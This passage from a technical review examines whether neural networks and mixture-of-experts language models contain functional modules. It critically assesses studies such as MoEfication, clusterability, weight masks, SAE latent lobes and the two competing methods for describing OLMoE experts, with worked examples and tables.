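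The branches differ in window size as well as wiring, however. The colour and curve branches both have the largest window on the image, 5 by 5 positions, which may suit some features better than others. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain fairly similar features, so window size alone can't explain why the two branches specialise differently.

"Branch Specialization" suggests that specialisation reinforces itself during training. The later layers of a branch can use only the features its earlier layers provide, so the earlier layers learn features that the later ones need, and the later ones learn to use them. This explanation doesn't transfer directly to MoE models, because an expert has a single layer of neurons and adds its output to a residual stream that every later layer can read.

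Layers without branches provide the more important evidence about dense models. Voss and colleagues studied the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches. They applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a matrix, to the absolute values of these weights. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so each kind tended to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The researchers therefore predicted that a layer with more branches would also divide by level of detail, and they found this division in a small model with four branches.

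This supports the idea that branches make an existing division more visible, but only for the first two layers. In AlexNet's later layers, which also have branches, the researchers saw dozens of small clusters that they could not confidently distinguish from noise. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes the earlier observations as qualitative. Bozoukov has since used SAEs to find more examples of branch specialization in five later blocks of InceptionV1 (*Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*).

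### Turning a dense layer into experts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, looked for similar groups in language models by splitting trained feed-forward layers into experts. They worked mainly with T5, a family of dense models whose neurons output exactly zero when they don't fire. In a T5-Large model they had fine-tuned, 90 percent of inputs each activated fewer than 5 percent of the neurons. If neurons that fire together were grouped together, the model could skip most groups without losing much performance.

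They divided each layer of T5-Large into 128 groups of 32 neurons. One method grouped neurons with similar input weights, which is grouping by direction. Another grouped neurons by co-occurrence, using the strength of their joint activity:

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m) = \sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

Here $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and only inputs on which both neurons fire contribute. A partitioning algorithm then looked for groups of equal size with strong connections inside them. Neither method changed the neurons' weights, so the layer still computed the same function if every group ran.

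The researchers then ran only 20 percent of the neurons. They compared four ways to choose the groups: an ideal choice based on how active each group would be, a small trained router that predicted this activity, a simpler choice based on the average of each group's input weights, and a crude choice based on the input weights of one random neuron from each group. On a reading-comprehension test where the original model scored 81.3 percent, the results were:

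| Grouping | Ideal choice | Trained router | Average-weights choice | One-neuron choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 29.2 |
| Similar input weights | 80.9 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 41.8 |
| Co-activation | 80.8 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 54.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layers contain functional partitions, because their models kept over 95 percent of their performance with 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters. But random groups of neurons do nearly as well if the choice of which groups to use is ideal. Because so few neurons fire, the 26 most active groups can include most of the strongest neurons however the neurons are grouped. The preserved performance is therefore evidence of sparse activity, but little evidence of modules.

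The last column is better evidence. In co-activation groups, one neuron's weights help predict whether the whole group matters, which suggests that the group's members behave alike. But part of this advantage may come from frequency. Neurons that fire often and strongly have large co-activation values with many others, so the algorithm may simply be grouping them together.

The routing results are consistent with this. In a smaller T5 model, the router chose some groups for more than 80 percent of inputs and others for less than 10 percent. Inputs sent to the rarely used groups resembled each other, while inputs sent to the most used groups did not. The most used groups look like the "standing committees" of MoE models, although this network had no experts during training. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks,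 so newer models seem to have a shared core too.

### Scoring the groups by function

A follow-up paper, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), tested whether such groups have functions that people can name. It used 576 yes-or-no problems, of which 529 required telling apart two senses of a word, 39 required telling true facts from false ones, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment.

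For each problem, they recorded each neuron's highest activation on every text and measured how well it separated the two answers. They labelled the best 1 percent of neurons in the layer as specialists. A group counted as functional if it contained more specialists for one type of problem than chance would predict, at a significance threshold of 0.001. They applied this test to T5, split into 16 groups per layer by the earlier method, and to a 16-expert version of Switch Transformer, an MoE model. The table gives the percentage of groups that passed.

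| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch Transformer | Its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |
| T5 | Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5 | Groups found after training | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

If the test worked as intended, only about 0.1 percent of random groups would pass. For word senses, over 20 percent pass because the test treats the problems as independent, but the same neuron can be a specialist for many of them. A group that happens to contain a few such neurons passes easily. We should therefore compare real groups with random ones. The difference is modest for word senses and large for facts and tasks.

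T5's groups pass nearly as often as Switch Transformer's experts for word senses and facts, and about half as often for tasks. So a dense model seems to contain much of the grouping that an MoE model has. The comparison favours T5 in one respect, since the researchers looked for its groups after training, while Switch Transformer had to learn with a fixed division. It is also partly circular, because neurons that fire together will get similar scores on almost any labelled data, so grouping neurons by firing will tend to put specialists together.

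An intervention avoids this circularity. The researchers added noise to the 10 percent of groups in T5's last four layers that scored best on four tasks. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. When the noise affected more than 6 percent of neurons, adding it to whole groups lowered accuracy more than adding it to the same number of top-scoring individual neurons.

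But accuracy also fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups. The experiment shows that the groups were important, but not that each has its own function, which the function claim requires.

In Switch Transformer the effect was much smaller. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 73.2 on seven tasks with all experts available, 74.5 with only functional experts in the last four layers, and 72.8 with only the same number of other experts in those layers. Fine-tuning may have let the remaining experts compensate for the excluded ones.

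Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of groups by function settled after about 15 percent of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75 percent. Rankings of random groups settled later than those of the real ones, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain why the groups settled earlier. Qiu, Huang and Fu later used such groups to fine-tune dense language models as MoE models without adding parameters (*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, 2023).

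These methods are harder to apply to current models. Zhang and colleagues note that their way of splitting a layer works only for neurons that output exactly zero when inactive, and most current models use smoother activation functions. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) reports interpretable groups of neurons in a more recent dense model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When the neurons are divided into 10 groups, one group covers writing in general. With 20 groups, creative, formal and professional writing each have their own. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the results don't establish that the model has a natural number of modules.

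### Clusters of weights

Another approach ignores activity and looks at which neurons have strong connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image networks as graphs, with neurons as points and the absolute sizes of weights as the strengths of the links. They divided each graph into 12 groups $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$ and measured

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

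where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$ and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all its neurons' links. Twelve completely isolated groups would give 0. Twelve random groups of equal size would give about 11, because eleven twelfths of each group's links would lead outside it.

Training usually lowered this value, but a few large weights can also make it low without any meaningful organisation. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within layers. Large networks trained on ImageNet photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. A medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, usually was not. The exceptions were trained with both pruning, which deletes small weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons.

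They also tested whether clusters appear when a task has separable parts. They placed two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of identical digits, where there is less reason to process the halves separately.

Strong connections are still a poor guide to function, since neurons that do the same job may not be connected. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides the attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) of GPT-2, an older language model, into about five communities by how they communicate. All five heads known for continuing repeated sequences are in one community. But of three heads that copy the right name to the output in a well-studied task, two are always in that community and the third never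 is.

### Masks and the reuse of modules

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network's weights, then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight on one part of the original task. A penalty favored deleting weights that weren't needed for that part. The remaining weights are the candidate module.

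They wanted to know whether networks use different modules for different functions and the same module whenever a function recurs. In a network that could add or multiply, they found some separation between the weights for each operation, especially in the middle layers. The evidence on reuse was negative. They trained networks to take four numbers and compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping the last two digits of each sum. One adding module would be enough for both, but the masks shared few weights:

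| Network and weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward, all except those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent, only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent, all except those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 percent. The networks had essentially learned addition twice. The second and fourth rows matter because a mask might find weights that can do a task even though the full network doesn't rely on them. Deleting the weights the mask found shows that the network relied on them for $a+b$ and barely used them for $c+d$.

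Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for sending data to a module, so the same weights have to both move the data and transform it. They also found that sharing depended more on whether two operations had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were alike.

An MoE model's router and shared residual stream remove some of the obstacles in this experiment, but the model may still develop the knowledge redundancy that Dai and colleagues describe. Csordás and colleagues found a related failure in a transformer, which also has a shared residual stream. They trained it to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then learned a weight mask on a subset of the commands. The masked model did badly on other commands that follow the same rules, so those commands had depended on separate weights.

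If dense networks keep several copies of one function, a family of features would not sit in a single group. Half of the partition claim would then be false, even with a perfect map of the networks' modules.

### SAE latents that fire together

Neurons in dense models are often polysemantic, so grouping them may mix unrelated concepts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents instead. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small dense model, and applied an SAE with about 16,000 latents to a middle layer.

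They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. To correct for how often each fires, they used several measures, of which the phi coefficient worked best:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of blocks in which the first and second latents fire, and $p_{12}$ is the share in which both fire. If each fires in 10 percent of blocks and both fire in 5 percent, $\phi$ is 0.44. If they fired independently, both would fire in 1 percent of blocks and $\phi$ would be 0.

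A clustering algorithm then divided the latents into "lobes" using only these values. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues tested whether these lobes also occupy different regions of space by clustering the latents again, this time by cosine similarity, and measuring how well one set of labels predicted the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than for randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and it beat a classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

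These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match. With 16,000 latents and two equal lobes, chance agreement is 50 percent, and 60 percent agreement would already be about 25 standard deviations above that. The correspondence also holds only for two or three coarse lobes, such as code and prose, far fewer than the 64 or 128 experts in a typical MoE layer.

The result seems to contradict the toy models, in which features that often occur together tend to be at right angles. The length of the blocks may explain the difference. A latent for semicolons and a latent for function names will both fire in a 256-token block of code, but seldom on the same token, so they rarely interfere. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) likewise argues that SAE latents can have similar directions as long as they don't fire on the same input.

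*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives another reason why neighbouring latents might not fire together. When a concept varies continuously, an SAE tends to cover it with many partly redundant latents, each covering a small region. For example, latents for neighbouring decades could have similar directions even though a date activates only one of them.

For very similar latents, similarity in direction does track similarity in activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two SAEs of different sizes and found that, at cosine similarities above 0.5, similarity in direction accounted for 87 percent of the variation in similarity of activity. But such pairs are often near-copies of one latent, so the result doesn't extend to broad groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025)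 shows that retraining can produce different latents, so the lobes need testing on more than one SAE.

### Testing for a shared effect

Li and colleagues didn't test whether the latents in a lobe affect the output in similar ways, and their data can't show whether they do. An SAE uses one set of weights to determine when a latent fires and another to set the direction it adds. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can therefore learn the right direction for a feature but almost never activate the latent when the feature is present. It argues that only an intervention can reveal the difference.

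*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) applies this standard to groups of attention heads that are active together. In two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing a group did significantly more damage than removing random heads. In OLMoE, the researchers accounted for routing and found groups that looked statistically sound, but the removal test did not confirm them. This result is about attention heads, not experts, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring function from co-occurrence in MoE models.

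Groups chosen for their effect can also span many layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies small sets of neurons that are necessary for a behaviour and, together with some neurons that always stay on, sufficient for it. The set for adding a plural "-s" has nine neurons in seven layers. The set for choosing between "there is" and "there are" has nine neurons in nine layers, the first and last of which are 29 layers apart. An expert belongs to one layer, so no expert could contain either set.

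## Describing what an expert does

Researchers have to search for groups of neurons in a dense model, but an MoE model's design already groups them into experts. It is harder to determine what each expert does. Routing counts and probes can only test labels that researchers chose in advance. Two research groups instead gave a language model examples of the text an expert handles and asked it to describe the expert. Herbst and colleagues conclude that each expert is a narrow specialist with a precise task, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that a typical expert handles many unrelated subjects. Both groups studied OLMoE, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

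### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues took 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, in passages of 32 tokens. For each expert $i$ they ranked every passage $s$ by the largest vector that the expert added to the residual stream at any token:

$$\text{score}(s, i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

They didn't rely on the gate weight alone, because the router can select an expert that then outputs almost nothing. In the four-expert example from the first section, the router sends the token (2, 1) to experts 1 and 2. Expert 1 scores 0.73 × 4 = 2.92 and expert 2 scores 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, so this token would count for much more in a description of expert 1 than in one of expert 2.

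The researchers kept each expert's 40 highest-scoring passages and gave 20 of them to Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the three tokens that the expert most promoted at its peaks. They found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. Gemini then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. To test the label, the researchers gave it to a second run of Gemini with 10 more of the expert's top passages and 10 passages on which other experts in the layer were active, and asked which passages fitted the label.

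The study covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,000 experts in total. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and scores in Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing braces in LaTeX formulas, and its outputs are largest at single-letter variables inside nested subscripts and superscripts. Its label scored a perfect 1. An expert in layer 14 has a label about the rules, statistics and character classes of role-playing games, and the label scored 0.82. The router mostly sends this expert ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into", and the expert promotes words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Herbst and colleagues conclude from cases like these that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

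However, the role-playing label can't cover everything that expert does. With even routing, each OLMoE expert would receive 12.5 percent of tokens, or 250,000 of the 2 million. Even if the actual load is uneven, role-playing games can't make up close to that share of a general collection of text. The label comes from the top 40 of about 62,500 passages, or less than 0.1 percent, so it is good evidence about when the expert's output is largest, but not about what the expert does when its output is smaller.

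Some labels are mixed even within that small sample. One OLMoE expert handles punctuation in chemical names and in sports scores, and another handles scientific suffixes and luxury goods vocabulary. An ERNIE expert handles algebraic variables and Japanese honorifics. Gemini produced these mixed labels even though its instructions asked for a single hypothesis and a common thread across all the examples.

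Other labels are vague. In layer 1 of OLMoE, dozens of experts have nearly indistinguishable labels about fragments of proper names or technical terms. A vague label can still score well on this test. If it fits all 10 of the expert's passages and 5 of the 10 others, its precision is 10/15 and its recall is 1, for an F1 score of 0.8.

Herbst and colleagues also examined five labels that failed and found most were too narrow. For an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", so Gemini labeled the expert as completing abbreviations. The expert also helped complete "answers" after "An" and "jungle" after "j", as well as file paths and web addresses. The label scored 0.46 because it missed 7 of the 10 test passages.

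### The trigger-and-target test

A label can fit an expert's passages without describing the expert's effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore had Gemini write new prompts from the labels alone. Each prompt has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They chose 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and used 20 hand-checked prompts for each expert.

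They then measured how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target word's score. Because the model's final vector is a sum, an expert's direct contribution is roughly the product of its output and the vector the model uses to score that word. On most of the matching prompts, the chosen expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. On control prompts, which Gemini had written for other experts in the same layer, the chosen expert was inactive 80 percent of the time.

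The control result shows little because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so a random expert does not run for 87.5 percent of tokens. The labelled experts ran slightly more often on the control prompts than random experts would.

Ranking in the top eight is also easier than it sounds. The 56 experts that don't run contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. An expert chosen at random would do this at most 12.5 percent of the time. The success rate was above half, so the labels do help predict when the router selects an expert and which words the expert promotes. When a trigger consisted of several tokens, the researchers gave the experts a small advantage by using the token with the highest routing weight.

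The test can't show that the label is complete. Suppose an expert handles both injuries and electronics, but its label mentions only injuries. Every prompt would be about injuries, and the expert could pass all of them. The measurement also covers only the expert's direct contribution, since nobody removed the expert to see what changed.

### What an expert receives and what it promotes

To check the labels without another language model, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups of words that the model represents similarly. They did this at several levels of detail, from 10 broad groups to 5,000 small ones. One of the smallest groups contains "bee", "Bees" and "Honey". Let $P$ be the distribution of an expert's tokens over the groups and $Q$ the average distribution for its layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

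$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no groups in common. The researchers calculated it once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes, and corrected for the divergence that a random sample of the same size would have. Three OLMoE experts had these scores:

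| Expert's label | Receives, 10 groups | Receives, 5,000 groups | Promotes, 10 groups | Promotes, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX braces | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, experts differed much more in what they promoted than in earlier layers, and the difference was largest with 5,000 groups. Herbst and colleagues take this as quantitative evidence that late experts perform narrow tasks. But an expert with many unrelated tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 10 equally common broad groups, each containing 500 equally common small ones. Three invented experts would score as follows:

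| What the expert promotes | 10 groups | 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad group | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One small group | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two small groups from every broad group | 0 | 0.98 |

The third expert promotes 20 unrelated kinds of word and, like the LaTeX and role-playing experts, has a low broad score and a high fine score. A single task can also produce these scores if its words are scattered across the broad groups. This is plausible because the broad groups aren't necessarily subjects. The only example that Herbst and colleagues print from the ten-group version is a set of word stems such as "analys" and "correl". The scores are evidence against the idea that an expert promotes everything in one broad group, but they can't distinguish one narrow task from many.

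The scores for what an expert receives are also limited because they depend only on the token, not its context. "And" in a game manual and "and" in a court ruling belong to the same group. If the router sent an expert only tokens from text about games, and most of them were common words, the expert would still look unspecialised.

The third expert in the table shows that a high-scoring label can describe the wrong property. Its label, about names from non-Western cultures, had an F1 score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues found on closer inspection that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy", "az" and "kin", and promotes fragments that look similar. Such fragments are common in transliterated names, but one of the expert's top passages was about the website GuruFocus.com. The researchers recommend treating expert labels as tentative summaries.

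### Descriptions built from SAE latents

Lasy and colleagues started from the router instead of the expert's output. Their method, RouterInterp, first finds which SAE latents cause the router to select an expert. Let $s_i$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the *other* experts, which expert $i$ has to beat. The routing margin is

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

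and the expert runs if the margin is positive. If a latent has strength $z_f$ and adds the direction $d_f$ to the stream, its estimated contribution to the margin is

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

where $\nabla m_i$ measures how the margin changes as the token's vector changes.

In the four-expert example, the token (2, 1) has scores of 2, 1, −1 and 0, and $k = 2$. To be selected, expert 2 needs a score above the second-highest score among the others, which is expert 4's score of 0, so its margin is 1. Suppose the vertical part of the token's vector comes from one latent with strength 1 and direction (0, 1). The margin's gradient is the row for expert 2 minus the row for expert 4, or (0, 1) − (0.5, −1) = (−0.5, 2), so the latent contributes 2. Without it, the token is (2, 0) and the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 1. Expert 2's margin falls from 1 to −1, and expert 4 replaces it. In a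 language model the estimate is approximate, because the layer's attention step comes between the point where the SAE reads the stream and the router.

Lasy and colleagues then compared each latent's average positive contribution when the router selected the expert with its average when the router didn't. They assigned each latent to at most one expert, preferring the one with the largest difference, and kept the top 45 latents for each expert. For every latent, they gathered passages where it was active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. They used Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, to turn these passages into a description, combining overlapping patterns and keeping distinct ones separate.

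To test whether latents are a suitable vocabulary for routing, they trained classifiers to predict from each token whether the router would select a given expert. The table gives average F1 scores for one layer of each model:

| Information the classifier uses | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest coordinates of the stream | 0.67 | 0.59 |
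| SAE latents | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The token alone is much more informative in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b, so how much routing depends on context varies between models. SAE latents were the best predictors in both models. They beat the largest coordinates in four of the five gpt-oss-20b layers the researchers tested. The exception was layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed the stream least accurately.

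RouterInterp's descriptions often combine unrelated subjects. An expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised", "blister" and "infarct", and to the names of electronic components, such as "diode" and "resistor". Its description also covers code, mathematical and legal notation, and the endings of brand names. Another expert responds to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

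### Counting an expert's subjects

A few odd combinations could be exceptions, so Lasy and colleagues measured how varied each expert's latents are. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. For each expert, they then counted the clusters that contain at least one of its 20 most predictive latents, and called this number $G$. On their reading, the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis predicts that an expert has a single subject, so $G$ should be 1. The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which unrelated micro-domains share an expert, predicts a value closer to 20.

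The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If the 20 latents fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The experts' latents are therefore more alike than random ones by this measure, but they cover far more than one cluster.

A value of 1 is a demanding standard, though. Suppose the 50 clusters are equally common in text and each cluster always uses the same experts. In gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts for each token, the average expert must handle 50 × 4/32 = 6.25 clusters. OLMoE runs 8 of 64, which gives the same number. An expert for medicine might handle separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and surgery, and $G$ doesn't measure how closely related the clusters are. Still, 11 clusters is a lot for one subject, since it is more than a fifth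 of the map.

The comparison with chance depends on the clusters being the same size. If 5 of the 50 clusters contained half the latents, and the other 45 shared the rest equally, 20 random latents would fall into about 13.4 clusters instead of 16.6. The experts would then look less coherent than the published comparison suggests. Shuffling the actual latents among experts would give a better baseline.

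The rule that assigns each latent to only one expert may also raise $G$. Suppose 20 latents about anatomy all help the router select the same four experts. The rule might give each expert five of them and fill its other 15 places with latents that matter less to it, which are more likely to be about something else.

Finally, $G$ depends on the quality of the SAE and of the descriptions of its latents. Of the four OLMoE layers with SAEs, layer 15 had the worst reconstruction, with 22 percent of the variation in the stream unexplained. The descriptions can also be broader than the evidence for them. One latent of the injuries-and-electronics expert is described as "brand and term suffixes", but both of its printed examples name microscopes from Leica or its predecessor Leitz. A more specific description could put the latent in another cluster.

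Lasy and colleagues report two further results in favour of superposed specialisation. In the first, they used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, such as scientific papers and computer code. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of all the tokens. Most of these ratios were close to 1 or below it, although a few experts had a ratio well above 1 for one part. This agrees with the Mixtral report's finding and extends it to a newer model, but it is evidence only against experts whose subjects match the divisions of the Pile.

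In the second, they limited how many of a token's active latents the routing classifier could use. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifier's F1 score was 0.28 with one latent and 0.79 with 128. This result doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because even if an expert received only medical text, a token's strongest latent might be about grammar, and the classifier would then need several latents to identify the subject.

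### The same test for both methods

Lasy and colleagues also applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to their own test, with the original instructions for writing labels. They scored a description by how well another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, could use it to predict whether the router selects the expert. Each expert's test contained 15 passages with tokens the router had sent to it, and 85 in which the expert never ran. The average F1 scores were:

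| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp scored highest in every layer of both models. In OLMoE, 19 percent of the labels from the strongest outputs scored exactly zero because they were too narrow, and the rest averaged about 0.38. RouterInterp's reported lead over token lists has varied between versions of the paper. Lasy and colleagues reported a gain over earlier methods of 77 percent in a version listed at ICLR, 57 percent in the ICML abstract, and about 65 percent in the latest version.

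Scores of 0.38 and 0.31 are well below the 0.8 or more that Herbst and colleagues reported for their labels, and much of the gap comes from the different shares of positive cases in the tests. As with the neuron probes, always answering "active" gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive cases. That is 0.67 with 10 positive and 10 negative passages, but only 0.26 with 15 positive and 85 negative ones.

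The vague label that accepts every positive passage and half the negative ones also scores higher on the balanced test (0.80) than on the other (0.41). The strongest-output labels in OLMoE score only slightly above the 0.26 baseline for no description, while RouterInterp's 0.60 is a clear improvement.

The balance can also affect which method wins. In gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues reported average precision and recall for RouterInterp and for two simpler methods. One summarises the expert's most frequent pairs of tokens, and the other describes passages with the highest router scores. From those averages we can estimate how often each description wrongly accepts a negative passage, and what it would score on a balanced test:

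| Method | Precision | Recall | Negatives accepted | Estimated F1, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Passages with high router scores | 0.30 | 0.81 | 33% | 0.76 |
| RouterInterp | 0.47 | 0.64 | 13% | 0.72 |

These conversions are rough because they start from averages over experts, so the small difference between the last two methods may not be real. RouterInterp's lead over the broad descriptions depends on a test that penalizes false alarms heavily.

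Lasy and colleagues chose a 15 percent share of positives because it is close to the 12.5 percent of tokens that an average expert receives. But the test uses passages, not single tokens. If routing were independent from token to token, even a 10-token passage would have a 74 percent chance of including at least one token routed to a given expert. Passages in which an expert never runs are therefore unusual, and a broad description may be enough to distinguish them from the positive passages.

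The scorer seems reasonably reliable. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81 percent.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The strongest-output labels were also at a disadvantage because Herbst and colleagues didn't design them to predict routing. They are based on an expert's largest outputs, so they describe what the expert does when it has the most effect, whereas RouterInterp's descriptions cover when the router selects it. If the router sends an expert 20 kinds of text but the expert outputs almost nothing for 19 of them, a narrow label could describe its effect correctly even though describing its routing would take a list of all 20.

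The two sets of instructions also tend to produce different answers. Herbst and colleagues asked for one hypothesis in at most 12 words, so an expert with several unrelated tasks would usually be labelled with the most obvious one. Lasy and colleagues gave Claude up to 45 groups of passages, each from a different latent, and allowed a separate description for each distinct pattern. They told it to merge similar groups and allowed it to report a single pattern. But a longer description can cover more cases whatever the expert does. Increasing the number of latents from 25 to 45 made the average description about 90 tokens longer and raised its score by about 0.03.

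The expert may also perform the same operation on the different subjects in RouterInterp's descriptions. Many of the injury tokens are fragments, such as "abras" and "haemat", and one of the electronics examples is the start of "rectifiers". Several of the expert's latents could reflect a single operation, completing technical words that the tokeniser has split. Many of Herbst and colleagues' labels describe operations of this kind. $G$ can't detect a shared operation because it groups latents by what their descriptions mean, so bruises and diodes count as different subjects even if the expert processes them in the same way. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing they need.

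Measuring the size of the expert's output for each subject would help settle the question. If the output is large for both injuries and electronics, and promotes different words for each, the expert has at least two tasks. If the output is negligible for one subject, that subject affects routing but has little effect on the result. For the role-playing expert, researchers could measure what share of its total output comes from text about games. Neither paper reports these figures, but both cover layers 11 and 15 of OLMoE, so researchers could measure them for experts that both methods have already described.

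## Sequences of experts across layers

If an expert handles both injuries and electronic components, knowing that it ran reveals little about the token, but knowing every expert that processed the token may reveal much more. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, but that an expert path, the sequence of experts that process a token across layers, has one meaning. They conclude that researchers should interpret paths rather than experts. Herbst and colleagues instead treat the whole expert as an interpretable module.

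### Experts as a distributed code

A router that selects 4 of 32 experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, has 35,960 possible sets in a single layer. Selecting 8 of 128, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, allows about 1.4 trillion. The possibilities multiply across layers. Even if we record only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, nine layers of 32 experts have $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths.

Suppose a model must distinguish four subjects using two layers with two experts each. In the early layer, expert A handles cookery and chess, and expert B handles anatomy and law. In the later layer, expert C handles cookery and anatomy, and expert D handles chess and law. Every expert handles two unrelated subjects, yet only cookery follows the path from A to C. Ten layers of this kind, with 20 experts in total, could distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subjects.

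This is a distributed representation in the sense of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, with experts as the elements instead of neurons. The routing claim would be false for every individual expert, even though the routing as a whole separated the subjects perfectly. But the counts only show that such a code is possible, and whether trained models use one has to be tested.

### What the router can read

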